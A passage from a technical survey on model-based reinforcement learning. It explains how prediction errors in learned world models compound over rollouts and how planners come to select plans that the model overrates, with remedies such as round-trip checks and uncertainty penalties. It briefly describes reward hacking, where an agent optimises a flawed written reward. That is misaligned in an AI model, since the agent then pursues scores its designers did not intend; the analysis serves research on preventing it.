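A correctly calculated risk measure can still lead to a harmful action if the model predicts a safe trip when the robot would crash. Whether the model predicts harm well enough for premise 1 depends on how errors grow during a rollout and which errors change the planner's choice.

### Three measures of a model's error

The one-step error is the distance between the predicted next state and the real one when the model starts from a real state. Engineers train most dynamics models to reduce this error. The multi-step error, or rollout error, is this distance after K steps when the model starts from a real state and then uses each prediction as the input for the next. The error in predicted return is the difference between the reward collected in the rollout and the reward the agent would really collect.

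Suppose two models of the warehouse robot both misplace it by 1 cm at every step. One always puts it too far to the left, so its rollout is 25 cm off after 25 steps. The other alternates between left and right, so its rollout is never more than 1 cm off. Models with the same one-step error can therefore have very different rollout errors. An error of 25 cm has no effect on the return on an open floor, but beside a shelf it can make the difference between a return of 10 and a return of −100.

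### How one-step errors accumulate

Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε. Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two states in one step under the same action. With L = 1.1, two states 10 cm apart can lead to predictions 11 cm apart.

Let e(k) be the rollout error after k steps. The error at the next step has two sources:

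- The model starts from a state that is already wrong by e(k), which contributes at most L × e(k).
- The model would make an error of up to ε even if it started from the correct state.

Therefore e(k + 1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε. The rollout begins at a real state, so e(0) = 0. The error is then at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After K steps,

e(K) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + ⋯ + L^(K−1)).

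For ε = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

| L | 5 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 11.6 |

The three cases give similar bounds after five steps. With L = 0.9, old errors fade and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.1. With L = 1, the errors add up. With L = 1.1, each early error keeps growing, so doubling the horizon from 25 to 50 steps makes the bound about 12 times larger.

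*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proved this bound for random environments as well. It also showed that L can be the smaller of the model's and the environment's amplification factors, and that some deterministic linear models reach the bound exactly. A designer can reduce the model's L by constraining the network, but a model with L below 1 would have a larger ε if the environment itself amplifies differences. For example, a pole that leans slightly further falls faster, and such a model cannot reproduce this.

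The bound also requires ε to hold at every state along the plan, not just on average.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns errors in a model's probabilities into a limit on the error in predicted return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let V be a policy's real expected return and V̂ its predicted return. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward for one step, and let ε_T be the largest total difference between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones. Then

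|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. It is squared in the second term, so the loss from wrong transitions grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

With a fixed horizon of H steps and no discounting, the error in predicted total reward can grow roughly with the square of H. A longer horizon has more steps at which the prediction can first go wrong, and more steps after each mistake at which the predicted reward can be wrong. Let d = ε_T/2, the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. A mistake at the first step can affect H − 1 later rewards, a mistake at the second H − 2, and so on. Multiplying each of these counts by d and adding the results gives dH(H − 1)/2.

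This sum overcounts, because a prediction that has already gone completely wrong cannot go wrong again. Lobel and Parr keep track of how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap, and derive the tight form

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

With a fixed horizon, correct rewards and d = 0.01, the old and tight limits are almost equal at 10 steps (0.45 and 0.44), but at 100 steps they are 49.5 and 36.6. At 1,000 steps the old limit is 4,995, which exceeds the maximum possible return of 1,000, while the tight limit is 900. The tight limit avoids these impossible values, but the return estimate from a model that is wrong 1% of the time can still be off by more than a third of the maximum return over 100 steps.

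Lobel and Parr show that their limit is tight with an example that resembles a machine breaking down. The machine earns 1 per step while it works and nothing after it fails. If the model describes a machine that never fails, but the real one fails with probability d at every step and never recovers, the prediction is as wrong as the theorem allows.

If a model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most some limit, the policy that the planner picks can be worse than the best policy by up to twice that limit, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one picked.

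A drawback of the lemma for robots is that it treats a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong, so a deterministic model that misplaces the robot by one millimetre at every step gets the largest possible ε_T. Asadi, Misra and Littman measure distance between states instead, but their bound on the error in predicted return assumes that reward changes gradually with the state. Reward changes abruptly at the edge of a shelf, where a tiny error in position can make the full 110-point difference between a safe trip and a crash.

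### From a biased prediction to a collision

A vehicle travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Suppose it approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s, and the model predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s² at full braking, which gives a stopping distance of 10 m. The planner adds a 1 m margin and starts braking 11 m before the obstacle. The actual deceleration is 4.5 m/s², so the vehicle needs 11.1 m and hits the obstacle.

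| Time since braking began | Predicted speed | Real speed | Predicted distance | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 9.50 m/s | 9.55 m/s | 0.975 m | 0.978 m |
| 1 s | 5.0 m/s | 5.5 m/s | 7.50 m | 7.75 m |
| 2 s | 0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 10.0 m | 11.0 m |

The error becomes a collision in four stages:

1. **Biased prediction.** In one step of 0.1 seconds, the model gets the speed wrong by 0.05 m/s and the position by 2.5 mm. A test of one-step accuracy could easily pass such a model.
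2. **Drifting rollout.** The bias has the same sign at every step, so the errors do not cancel. The speed error grows in proportion to time and the position error with its square. After 20 steps the position is wrong by a full metre, 400 times the first step's error.
3. **Misjudged distance to the limit.** The rollout ends 1 m short of the obstacle, but the real vehicle has no room left.
4. **Wrong action.** The planner keeps driving at full speed until it is 11 m away, when it should have braked earlier. The vehicle hits the obstacle at 1 m/s.

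Whether a margin is large enough depends on the speed. At 5 m/s, the same model predicts a stop in 2.5 m and the vehicle needs 2.8 m, so a 1 m margin is enough. At 20 m/s, the model predicts 40 m and the vehicle needs 44.4 m, so the error is much larger than the margin. An engineer who tested the vehicle only at low speed would not discover this.

Risk aversion does not help if all the models share the bias. If the models in an ensemble predict decelerations from 4.9 to 5.1 m/s², the longest predicted stopping distance is 10.2 m, and a planner that uses the worst-case prediction still accepts the plan. The planner would reject the plan if even one model predicted a deceleration of 4.5 m/s².

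Such a bias can arise even when a model fits its data well. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) found this with MBPO, a method that trains a policy on simulated experience. The paper compared the model's average error on data from all the policies the agent had used so far with its error on 1,000 new samples from the current policy. The error was higher for the current policy on two simulated running and hopping tasks. Training the model until it converged on all the stored data did not noticeably reduce its error on new data, because the agent had changed its behaviour and moved to states that were rare in the old data. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight to data from policies similar to the current one. They could not rely on the current policy's data alone because each policy collects too few samples.

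### What drives errors over long horizons

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured which properties of a task make long predictions fail. Their main test system had three state variables and an adjustable number ρ, which plays much the same role as L. A disturbance eventually dies out if ρ is below 1 and grows if ρ is above 1. They trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on 100 others.

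The system's stability had the largest effect on prediction error. In stable systems the error rose briefly and then levelled off, as the bound predicts for L below 1. Accuracy fell quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 the errors grew too fast for Lambert and colleagues to plot. Adding noise to the system made predictions less accurate but did not make the errors grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on error growth when the dynamics were comparable. Changing the network's depth or size also made little difference on this system, and no type of model was the most accurate on every task.

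Some of the measured error came from the design of the test. Lambert and colleagues randomly changed the effect of the actions in every trajectory, and no model could have learned these changes. When they removed the actions, the error was about 100 times smaller but grew in a similar pattern. In most cases, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

These results are unfavourable for safe exploration because many dangerous tasks involve unstable systems. A balancing robot or a hovering quadrotor falls unless it constantly corrects small deviations. Prediction errors grow fastest in such systems because of their physics, which a larger network would not change.

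### Models that predict well but plan badly

In many recent world models, an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and the model predicts how an action changes these numbers. The planner looks for actions that the model predicts will bring the latent state close to that of a goal image. Several studies from 2026 show that low prediction error does not guarantee good plans in such systems.

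In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared their model, SALT, with LeWorldModel, a compact model trained to predict one step ahead. SALT predicts the next latent state by multiplying the current one by a matrix and adding a vector, both determined by the action. How much an error is amplified therefore depends only on the actions, not the state. SALT's one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times that of LeWorldModel, yet it reached the goal in 92.7% of episodes on average across four tasks, compared with 82.7% for LeWorldModel. On a block-pushing task, SALT's rollouts were less accurate than LeWorldModel's for the first four steps and more accurate after that. Over 20 steps, SALT's rollout error grew by a factor of 6.3, while LeWorldModel's grew by a factor of 12.8.

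Rollout error does not fully explain the difference either. SALT's largest advantage, 26.7 percentage points, came on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, even though the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the horizon. Zhang, Du and colleagues also counted failures in which a plan looked good until the robot executed it, meaning that the predicted cost rose more than fivefold once the model received an observation of the actual result. These failures made up 23.3% of LeWorldModel's episodes on the cube task and 2.0% of SALT's. The comparison used only one trained model per method for each task.

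*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, tested three trained versions whose one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. The task was to steer a point through a door between two rooms. For nearby goals, more accurate versions succeeded more often. For distant goals, the least accurate version succeeded in 80% of episodes and the others in 26% and 14%. The two more accurate versions ended up farther from the goal than random actions did. This is a counterexample to the usual assumption that more accurate predictions lead to better control, but it comes from one task and one random seed, so it is not evidence that inaccuracy helps.

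One cause is how the planner measures progress. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall can have similar latent states even though the route between them is long. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) trained LeWorldModel to predict several steps ahead and to estimate whether one state is reachable from another within a given number of steps. On a navigation task with a wall, success rose from 52.8% to 69.6% with the multi-step training alone, to 60.0% with the reachability training alone, and to 74.8% with both. It reached 83.6% in the main comparison, where the planner could also use the reachability estimates to score plans.

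These experiments counted failures to reach a goal, not harm. They still weaken premise 1, because they show that low prediction error does not guarantee that the planner will rank actions correctly. When a planner plots a shortcut through a wall, it is relying on a wrong distance estimate, and safety also depends on that distance.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models (2026)* concludes that several remedies for compounding errors are useful but none eliminates the problem. The survey *World Models* (2026) identifies keeping rollouts short as the most widely adopted remedy. MBPO, for example, starts many short rollouts from real states so that errors have little time to grow.

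Short rollouts can leave out the hazard. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a five-step rollout covers 5 m at 10 m/s, so the obstacle first appears in a rollout when it is 5 m away. Even if the vehicle then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at 7.4 m/s. A planner can add an estimate of the return after the last simulated step, but the agent has to learn that estimate too, and it can be wrong about the same obstacle.

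*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) separated the effect of a short planning horizon from that of prediction error by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no errors. The planner controlled a simulated robot arm on 16 tasks and looked five steps ahead. With the simulator, it succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was 20 steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% at the longer distance. Making the learned model's predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend the distance over which it ranked actions reliably. A planner with a short horizon can therefore fail even with a perfect model, because good and bad actions look much the same before their consequences appear.

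Multi-step models are designed to make longer rollouts accurate. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model with a separate function for each number of steps, so the eighth function predicts the state after eight actions directly from the real starting state. The model never takes its own predictions as input, which removes one of the two sources of error in the bound. It matched or outperformed a one-step model on three standard control tasks, with predictions of up to eight steps.

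Each function can still be biased. If the training data come from a vehicle with good brakes, a function that predicts the stopping point directly will put it at 10 m, just as the rollout did. The method also has to learn the effects of many more inputs. Four possible actions give 65,536 sequences of eight, most of which will never occur in the data. Asadi, Kim and colleagues' main analysis assumes an environment without randomness, and they left large image-based tasks to future work.

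A variant that needs less compute keeps the one-step model but trains it on its own rollouts. The benefit depends on the model and soon levels off as the training rollouts get longer. In Alrasheed and colleagues' tests, training on five-step rollouts let one model rank actions reliably over ten steps instead of five, but training on up to 20 steps brought no further gain. Training on rollouts raised SALT's average success rate from 84.4% to 92.7% but lowered LeWorldModel's from 82.7% to 77.8%.

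Frequent replanning, the third remedy, removes accumulated drift, but it does not lengthen the horizon or correct a bias in the model. When Alrasheed and colleagues' planner planned five steps ahead toward a distant goal, replanning after every step raised success only from 23% to 30%, compared with 36% to 52% for 30-step rollouts. Adding intermediate targets five steps apart raised the five-step planner's success to 76%, but these targets came from an expert's successful run, which an agent exploring a new environment does not have.

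Replanning works only while a better action remains available. If the vehicle had started braking 16.7 m from the obstacle, with a planned deceleration of 3 m/s², the planner could have braked harder when the speed fell too slowly. When the vehicle starts 11 m away at full braking, it cannot brake any harder. After 0.1 seconds, its measured speed is 9.55 m/s instead of the predicted 9.50 m/s. The planner may correctly infer that the brakes are weak, but every plan now ends in a collision.

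The collision became unavoidable 11.1 m before the obstacle, when all the vehicle's observations still matched the model. Replanning ten times as often would have revealed the weak brakes sooner, but still too late. The planner could have avoided the collision only by approaching more slowly or testing the brakes earlier.

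## How planners exploit the errors of a learned model

In the braking example, the model made the same error about every plan. Usually the error varies from plan to plan, and searching over plans then makes its effect worse. A planner compares hundreds of plans and keeps the one with the best predicted score. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it. Choosing a plan because the model overrates it is called model exploitation.

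### Random error and selected error

Suppose a planner compares N equally good plans, and the model's errors in predicting their returns are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The predicted return of a randomly chosen plan is correct on average, but the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return. Because the plans are equally good, this is the plan with the largest signed error.

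The expected value of that largest error is at most σ√(2 ln N). To see why, call the largest error M and take any positive number t. The quantity exp(tM) cannot exceed the sum of exp(te) over the errors e of all N plans, and each term of that sum has an expected value of exp(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, exp(tE[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)]. Together these give exp(tE[M]) ≤ N exp(t²σ²/2), or, after taking logarithms,

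E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N).

For N = 300 the limit is 3.4σ and the actual value is about 2.9σ, so an unbiased model overestimates the chosen plan by nearly three standard deviations. The usual test of a model, its average error on held-out data, measures σ but not this overestimate.

The same selection favours plans whose harm the model underestimates. Suppose the warehouse robot can choose among 300 variants of the short route, each with a true crash probability of 0.05, and the model's estimates of this probability have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Every variant has a true expected return of 4.5, which is worse than the detour's 6. But the variant with the highest predicted return, about 7.7, has an estimated crash probability of about 0.021, so the planner chooses it over the detour and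 the robot crashes more than twice as often as predicted.

The effect is weaker in practice because real plans differ in quality. If the true returns of the candidates are also Gaussian, with standard deviation τ, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any difference in predicted return is real. Early in a search the candidates differ a lot, so most of a predicted advantage is real. Once the planner has narrowed the search to similar plans, τ is small, and the planner ranks them mostly by the model's errors unless those errors have shrunk as much.

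If the errors were Gaussian and of a fixed size, searching more candidates would do little extra damage, since going from 300 to 9,000 would raise the limit only from 3.4σ to 4.3σ. But some planners, including Chua and colleagues', sample new candidates near the best earlier ones, so they can move step by step into regions where the model is much less accurate than usual.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

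A planner needs only the ranking of plans to be right, so an inaccurate model can still be safe to plan with. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines two models of the dynamics as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders by expected return. In practice, one model is learned and the other is the real dynamics.

Such reversals can occur even when the model ranks all the obvious choices correctly. Suppose the short route's real crash probability is 0.02 and the model's estimate is 0.03. The short route then returns 7.8 in reality and 6.7 in the model, the detour returns 6, and staying parked returns 0, so the model ranks the three correctly. A policy that takes the short route with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays parked really returns 6.24, which is better than the detour, but the model predicts 5.36 and so ranks it below the detour.

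The paper proves that such reversals are unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough to contain an open subset, which roughly means some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from its own. On any such set, two models are exploitable if they are not equivalent and neither is trivial. Two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set identically, and a model is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

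The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the expected return under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the two expected returns always rise and fall together, and the paper shows that the models must be equivalent.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Models that are not equivalent rank some policies differently by definition, and the proof shows only that they differ in more than ties. The theorem matters in practice because a learned model will almost never reproduce the true ranking of all policies.

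The result also holds for policies that are nearly deterministic and for policies close to the best one. If "close to the best" refers to real returns, a reversal within that second set lowers the real return by no more than the tolerance that defines the set.

Reward hacking is the analogous problem with a wrong reward function, where the designer's written reward and the intended reward rank two policies in opposite orders. The paper shows that every case of model exploitation can be turned into one of reward hacking by keeping the true dynamics and constructing a reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies. The converse is false. If neither the reward nor any policy in the set depends on the state, the dynamics do not affect the return, so no model error can reverse a ranking, but a wrong reward still can.

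The two problems also differ when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Under mild conditions, some imperfect but unhackable reward is guaranteed to exist. No such guarantee is known for models, and the paper leaves open what conditions would provide one.

### The safe horizon

Small reversals may be harmless, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Let δ be the largest total-variation error, the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states in the worst state and action. For rewards between 0 and 1, the models are not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

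H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

This follows from the tight form of the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in any policy's predicted return by B. If the two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so B must exceed ε. H is the horizon at which B reaches ε.

With ε = 1, the largest reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with 1% error has a safe horizon of 11 steps, and one with 5% error about 5.5 steps. The common choice γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, which would require an error of about 0.01%.

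A tolerance of 1 is also loose when one outcome is a disaster. The warehouse robot's rewards range from −100 to 10, so the formula applies only after rescaling, and ε = 1 then equals 110 points, the whole difference between a safe trip and a crash. Reducing the tolerance to 11 points (ε = 0.1) shortens the safe horizon to 3.7 steps at 1% error and 2.0 steps at 5%.

The formula is exact for the worst case, which the paper illustrates with a dead end. One action is safe, the other leads with probability δ to a state that gives no further reward, and the model swaps the two actions. Safe exploration has to guard against this kind of mistake, but most mistakes are milder. The paper also computes the actual reversals for two pairs of models, found by random search, with γ = 0.9 and total-variation errors of 0.81 and 0.64. The largest tolerances these reversals exceeded were 0.66 and 4.35, whereas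 the theorem rules out only reversals above 8.79 and 8.52.

The theorem therefore does not establish how large a typical reversal is, whether it involves any harm, or whether a planner will find it. It applies only to environments with finitely many states and actions. Like the simulation lemma, it can count an error of one millimetre as the largest possible error, in which case δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only two steps.

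### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners find such errors in three published latent world models: DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWorldModel. Their main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM), the standard form of the search that Chua and colleagues used. In each of 30 iterations, it sampled 300 action sequences and kept the best 30. They executed the current plan in the simulator after every iteration to see whether further search helped.

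On the Wall task, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate of DINO-WM's plans peaked at 0.56 after 11 search iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 iterations, the success rate was 0.28. The final plan after 30 iterations failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. On every problem where Tian and colleagues could compare the two, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

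They repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the candidates and gives more weight to those with low predicted cost. Among problems solved at some iteration, the "lost" column gives the share that the final plan fails to solve. The last two columns give the final plan's success rate without and with a remedy called the round-trip check.

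| Planner | World model and task | Lost | Success | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | DINO-WM, Wall | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| CEM | DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| CEM | LeWorldModel, Reacher | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| MPPI | JEPA-WM, Wall | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| MPPI | LeWorldModel, Cube | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CEM | LeWorldModel, Cube | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| CEM | JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
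| CEM | LeWorldModel, PushT | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| CEM | LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| MPPI | LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| CEM | JEPA-WM, PushT | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| CEM | DINO-WM, PushT | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| CEM | DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of these lost none, so a long search does not always lead to exploitation.

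The model's predictions were little help in identifying which plans would fail. Tian and colleagues scored each plan in several ways and measured how well each score separated failures from successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task where a robot arm moves a cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing. The search selects plans whose predicted final state looks like the goal, so even a bad plan's predicted final state looks like ordinary data.

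Limiting actions to the range in the training data cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. It changed nothing on Cube, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a fault in the data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the true change in position for each action, though its validation error looked normal. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the share of lost problems to 5%.

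The 52% is therefore not typical of world models in general. But the fault had gone unnoticed in a published dataset, the standard test had not revealed it, and the search found it within a few dozen iterations. The comparison of predicted and true costs fits the selection effect. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates at iteration 10 also appeared in their true costs, but only 44% did at iteration 20.

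All these results come from executing a single plan to its end. With the published settings for Wall, the planner stops each search after 10 iterations and then replans, and it succeeded on 88% of problems with its second plan. Replanning hides much of the damage when a failed attempt does no harm, but a robot that can crash may not get a second attempt.

### The round-trip check

The remedy uses the fact that a plan, unlike a predicted image, comes with the actions that are supposed to produce it. It works as follows:

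1. Train a small network on real data to infer, from two consecutive latent states, which actions led from one to the other.
2. For each candidate plan, let the world model predict the latent states as usual.
3. Apply the small network to these predicted states and compare the actions it infers with the planned ones.
4. Add the mismatch to the candidate's predicted cost.

If the world model underestimates how far an action moves the agent, the predicted movement looks like the result of a smaller action than the planned one, and the plan gets a penalty.

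The models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many five-action sequences lead to the same state. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, it predicted this sum almost perfectly, while a version that inferred each action separately did no better than predicting their average.

The check raised success in all seven combinations that had lost many problems, and the gain was statistically significant in five. In the other six, it brought no significant gain, and success fell in five of them. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. Tian and colleagues recommend running their test first and adding the check only where a planner needs it.

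A planner can also exploit the check. Once the mismatch is part of the score, the search favours plans that exploit errors in both the small network and the world model. Such plans appear to be harder to find than plans that exploit the world model alone. On Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 after 30 iterations to 0.65 after 60, still far above the 0.28 without it. On Cube, the longer search did not reduce success.

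### Penalties on uncertain rollouts

Risk aversion, the remedy that the argument for cautious planning relies on, can help. In the example with 300 variants of the short route, CVaR at 5% multiplies the winner's estimated crash probability of 0.021 by 20, so the planner takes the detour. But CVaR is also estimated, and the planner selects the variant with the best estimate. If the planner simulates each variant 100 times and the true crash probability is 0.05, each variant has about a 1 in 169 chance of showing no crashes. The probability that at least one of the 300 variants shows none is 83%, and that variant's estimated CVaR is then the full 10.

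A planner can overestimate the value of the plan it picks even with a perfect model, but fresh rollouts of that plan would expose the mistake. They don't help when the model is wrong, because it makes the same error every time. The planner then needs some other indication that the model may be wrong.

Researchers worked out the main ways to use such a warning for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot collect more. Model errors are especially damaging there because no new data will correct them. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

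r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent then trains on the penalised rewards as if they were real.

Yu and colleagues prove that this is safe if u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. With a suitable λ, the penalised return of every policy is then a lower bound on its real return. The selection effect can no longer lead the planner to overestimate its return, because even the policy with the highest penalised return has a real return at least that high.

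The theory requires a severe penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99 in the general form of the proof, so a total-variation error of 1% reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, almost the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ by hand. For u they use the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state and reward, and they state that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees".

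*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's error is guaranteed to stay below a limit, and unknown ones. In simulation, any unknown pair leads to a halt state that has a large negative reward and that the agent cannot leave. In practice, a pair counts as unknown if the predictions of any two networks in an ensemble of four differ by more than a chosen threshold.

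The difference matters for safety because MOPO only penalizes uncertainty, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. If the short route crosses an unfamiliar floor and the penalties add up to 3, its predicted return falls from 10 to 7, and the planner still prefers it to the detour. A robot that must not crash needs something closer to MOReL's prohibition. Yu and colleagues see MOPO's tolerance of uncertainty as an advantage because the agent can take a few uncertain steps to reach something better than anything in the data. In one test, their agent learned to make a simulated half-cheetah jump from recordings of it running, and scored 4,017, while the best recorded run would have scored 1,809.

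When Kidambi and colleagues trained policies directly in the learned model, without the halt state, performance on three simulated robots often dropped after a few hundred rounds of improvement, as it did for Tian and colleagues' planners. With the halt state, learning stayed stable, and the return in the pessimistic model never rose much above the real return. Their formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a model error of 1% in the known region, it allows the pessimistic model to overestimate a return by 198, which is almost the full range of possible returns, from −100 to 100.

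### Risk aversion as the penalty

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses no separate penalty. Its method, 1R2R, samples several possible next states from an ensemble of networks, keeps mainly those with the lowest estimated value, and trains the policy on the result. This applies the adversary behind CVaR at every step. Where the networks disagree, the sampled states vary widely and the worst have low estimated values, so the policy learns to avoid those regions.

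If the models' predictions are Gaussian and value changes linearly with the next state, CVaR at 10% lowers the value of an action by

1.755 |K| √(σ_E² + σ_A²).

Here K is the rate at which value changes with the next state, σ_E measures the disagreement among the networks, and σ_A measures the environment's randomness. The formula covers both kinds of uncertainty, but a large value of one makes the reduction less sensitive to the other. With σ_A = 1, raising σ_E from 0 to 0.3 increases the reduction by only 4%, so in a noisy environment moderate disagreement among the networks has little effect on the policy. Rigter and colleagues suggest that separate controls for the two kinds may be important when the estimates are poor.

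On standard datasets recorded from simulated robots, training without risk aversion often diverged or produced worse policies. A hopping robot trained on one mixed dataset scored 92.9 with CVaR and 55.3 without it, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

In a currency-trading task with random exchange rates, CVaR raised the average over the worst 10% of runs from 31.4 to 64.0 but lowered the average over all runs from 99.7 to 78.8. A version with a single network, which cannot measure disagreement between networks, averaged 61.3 over the worst 10%. Nearly all the benefit in this task therefore came from aversion to the randomness of exchange rates rather than to uncertainty about the model.

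Rigter and colleagues also chose the rollout length and the degree of risk aversion by testing policies in each task's real environment, which is not an option when an agent must not cause harm while learning.

### What the benchmark gains really measured

These methods owe their reputation largely to such benchmarks, but later work offers a different explanation for the results. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left everything else unchanged in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The methods that penalise uncertainty then failed completely on most tasks, although their performance should have improved if model error were the only problem.

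The value estimates exploded because the agent trained on short rollouts from recorded states, as in MBPO. The agent must estimate the value of the state where each rollout stops. Some states appear only as the last state of a rollout, so the agent never tries an action there and never corrects its estimate. Training spreads these arbitrary values to other states and favours the highest of them, so the estimates keep growing.

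An uncertainty penalty hides the problem because it happens to discourage the agent from visiting such states. With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty to penalize, so the problem returns. Sims and colleagues also checked the rewards that the agent collected in the learned model without a penalty. These rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones, but rewards of around 100 million would have been needed to explain the inflated values. Exploitation of the dynamics model was therefore not the main failure on this benchmark, and the penalties' success there is poor evidence that they prevent it. 1R2R trains on the same kind of short rollouts, so its divergence without risk aversion may have the same cause.

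The penalties are still widely used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a broad introduction, presents them as the usual protection in offline model-based learning, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of MOPO's penalty to train controllers for real robots. They are also well known to limit performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in the data. In Yu and colleagues' own results, the penalty improved the score on 11 of 12 datasets. On the other, half of which came from an expert hopping robot, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while imitating the data scored 111.9.

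### Why every version needs uncertainty where the model is wrong

Tian and colleagues' experiments give cleaner evidence because their planner scores complete plans and has no learned value estimates that could diverge. In the Wall environment, they penalized disagreement among five versions of DINO-WM's predictor. The success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.61, about half the gain from correcting the faulty position data.

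The selection effect explains why such a penalty can fall short. A planner with a penalty ranks equally good plans by how much the model overrates them, minus the penalty. If the penalty is at least as large as the model's error for every plan, no plan can look better than it is. Suppose this holds for 299 of 300 equally good plans, but the model overrates the last one by 8 points and the uncertainty estimate for it is zero. The estimate is adequate for more than 99% of the plans, yet the planner chooses the one where it is wrong. An uncertainty estimate that matches the error well on average is therefore not enough, because the planner favors plans whose error is underestimated.

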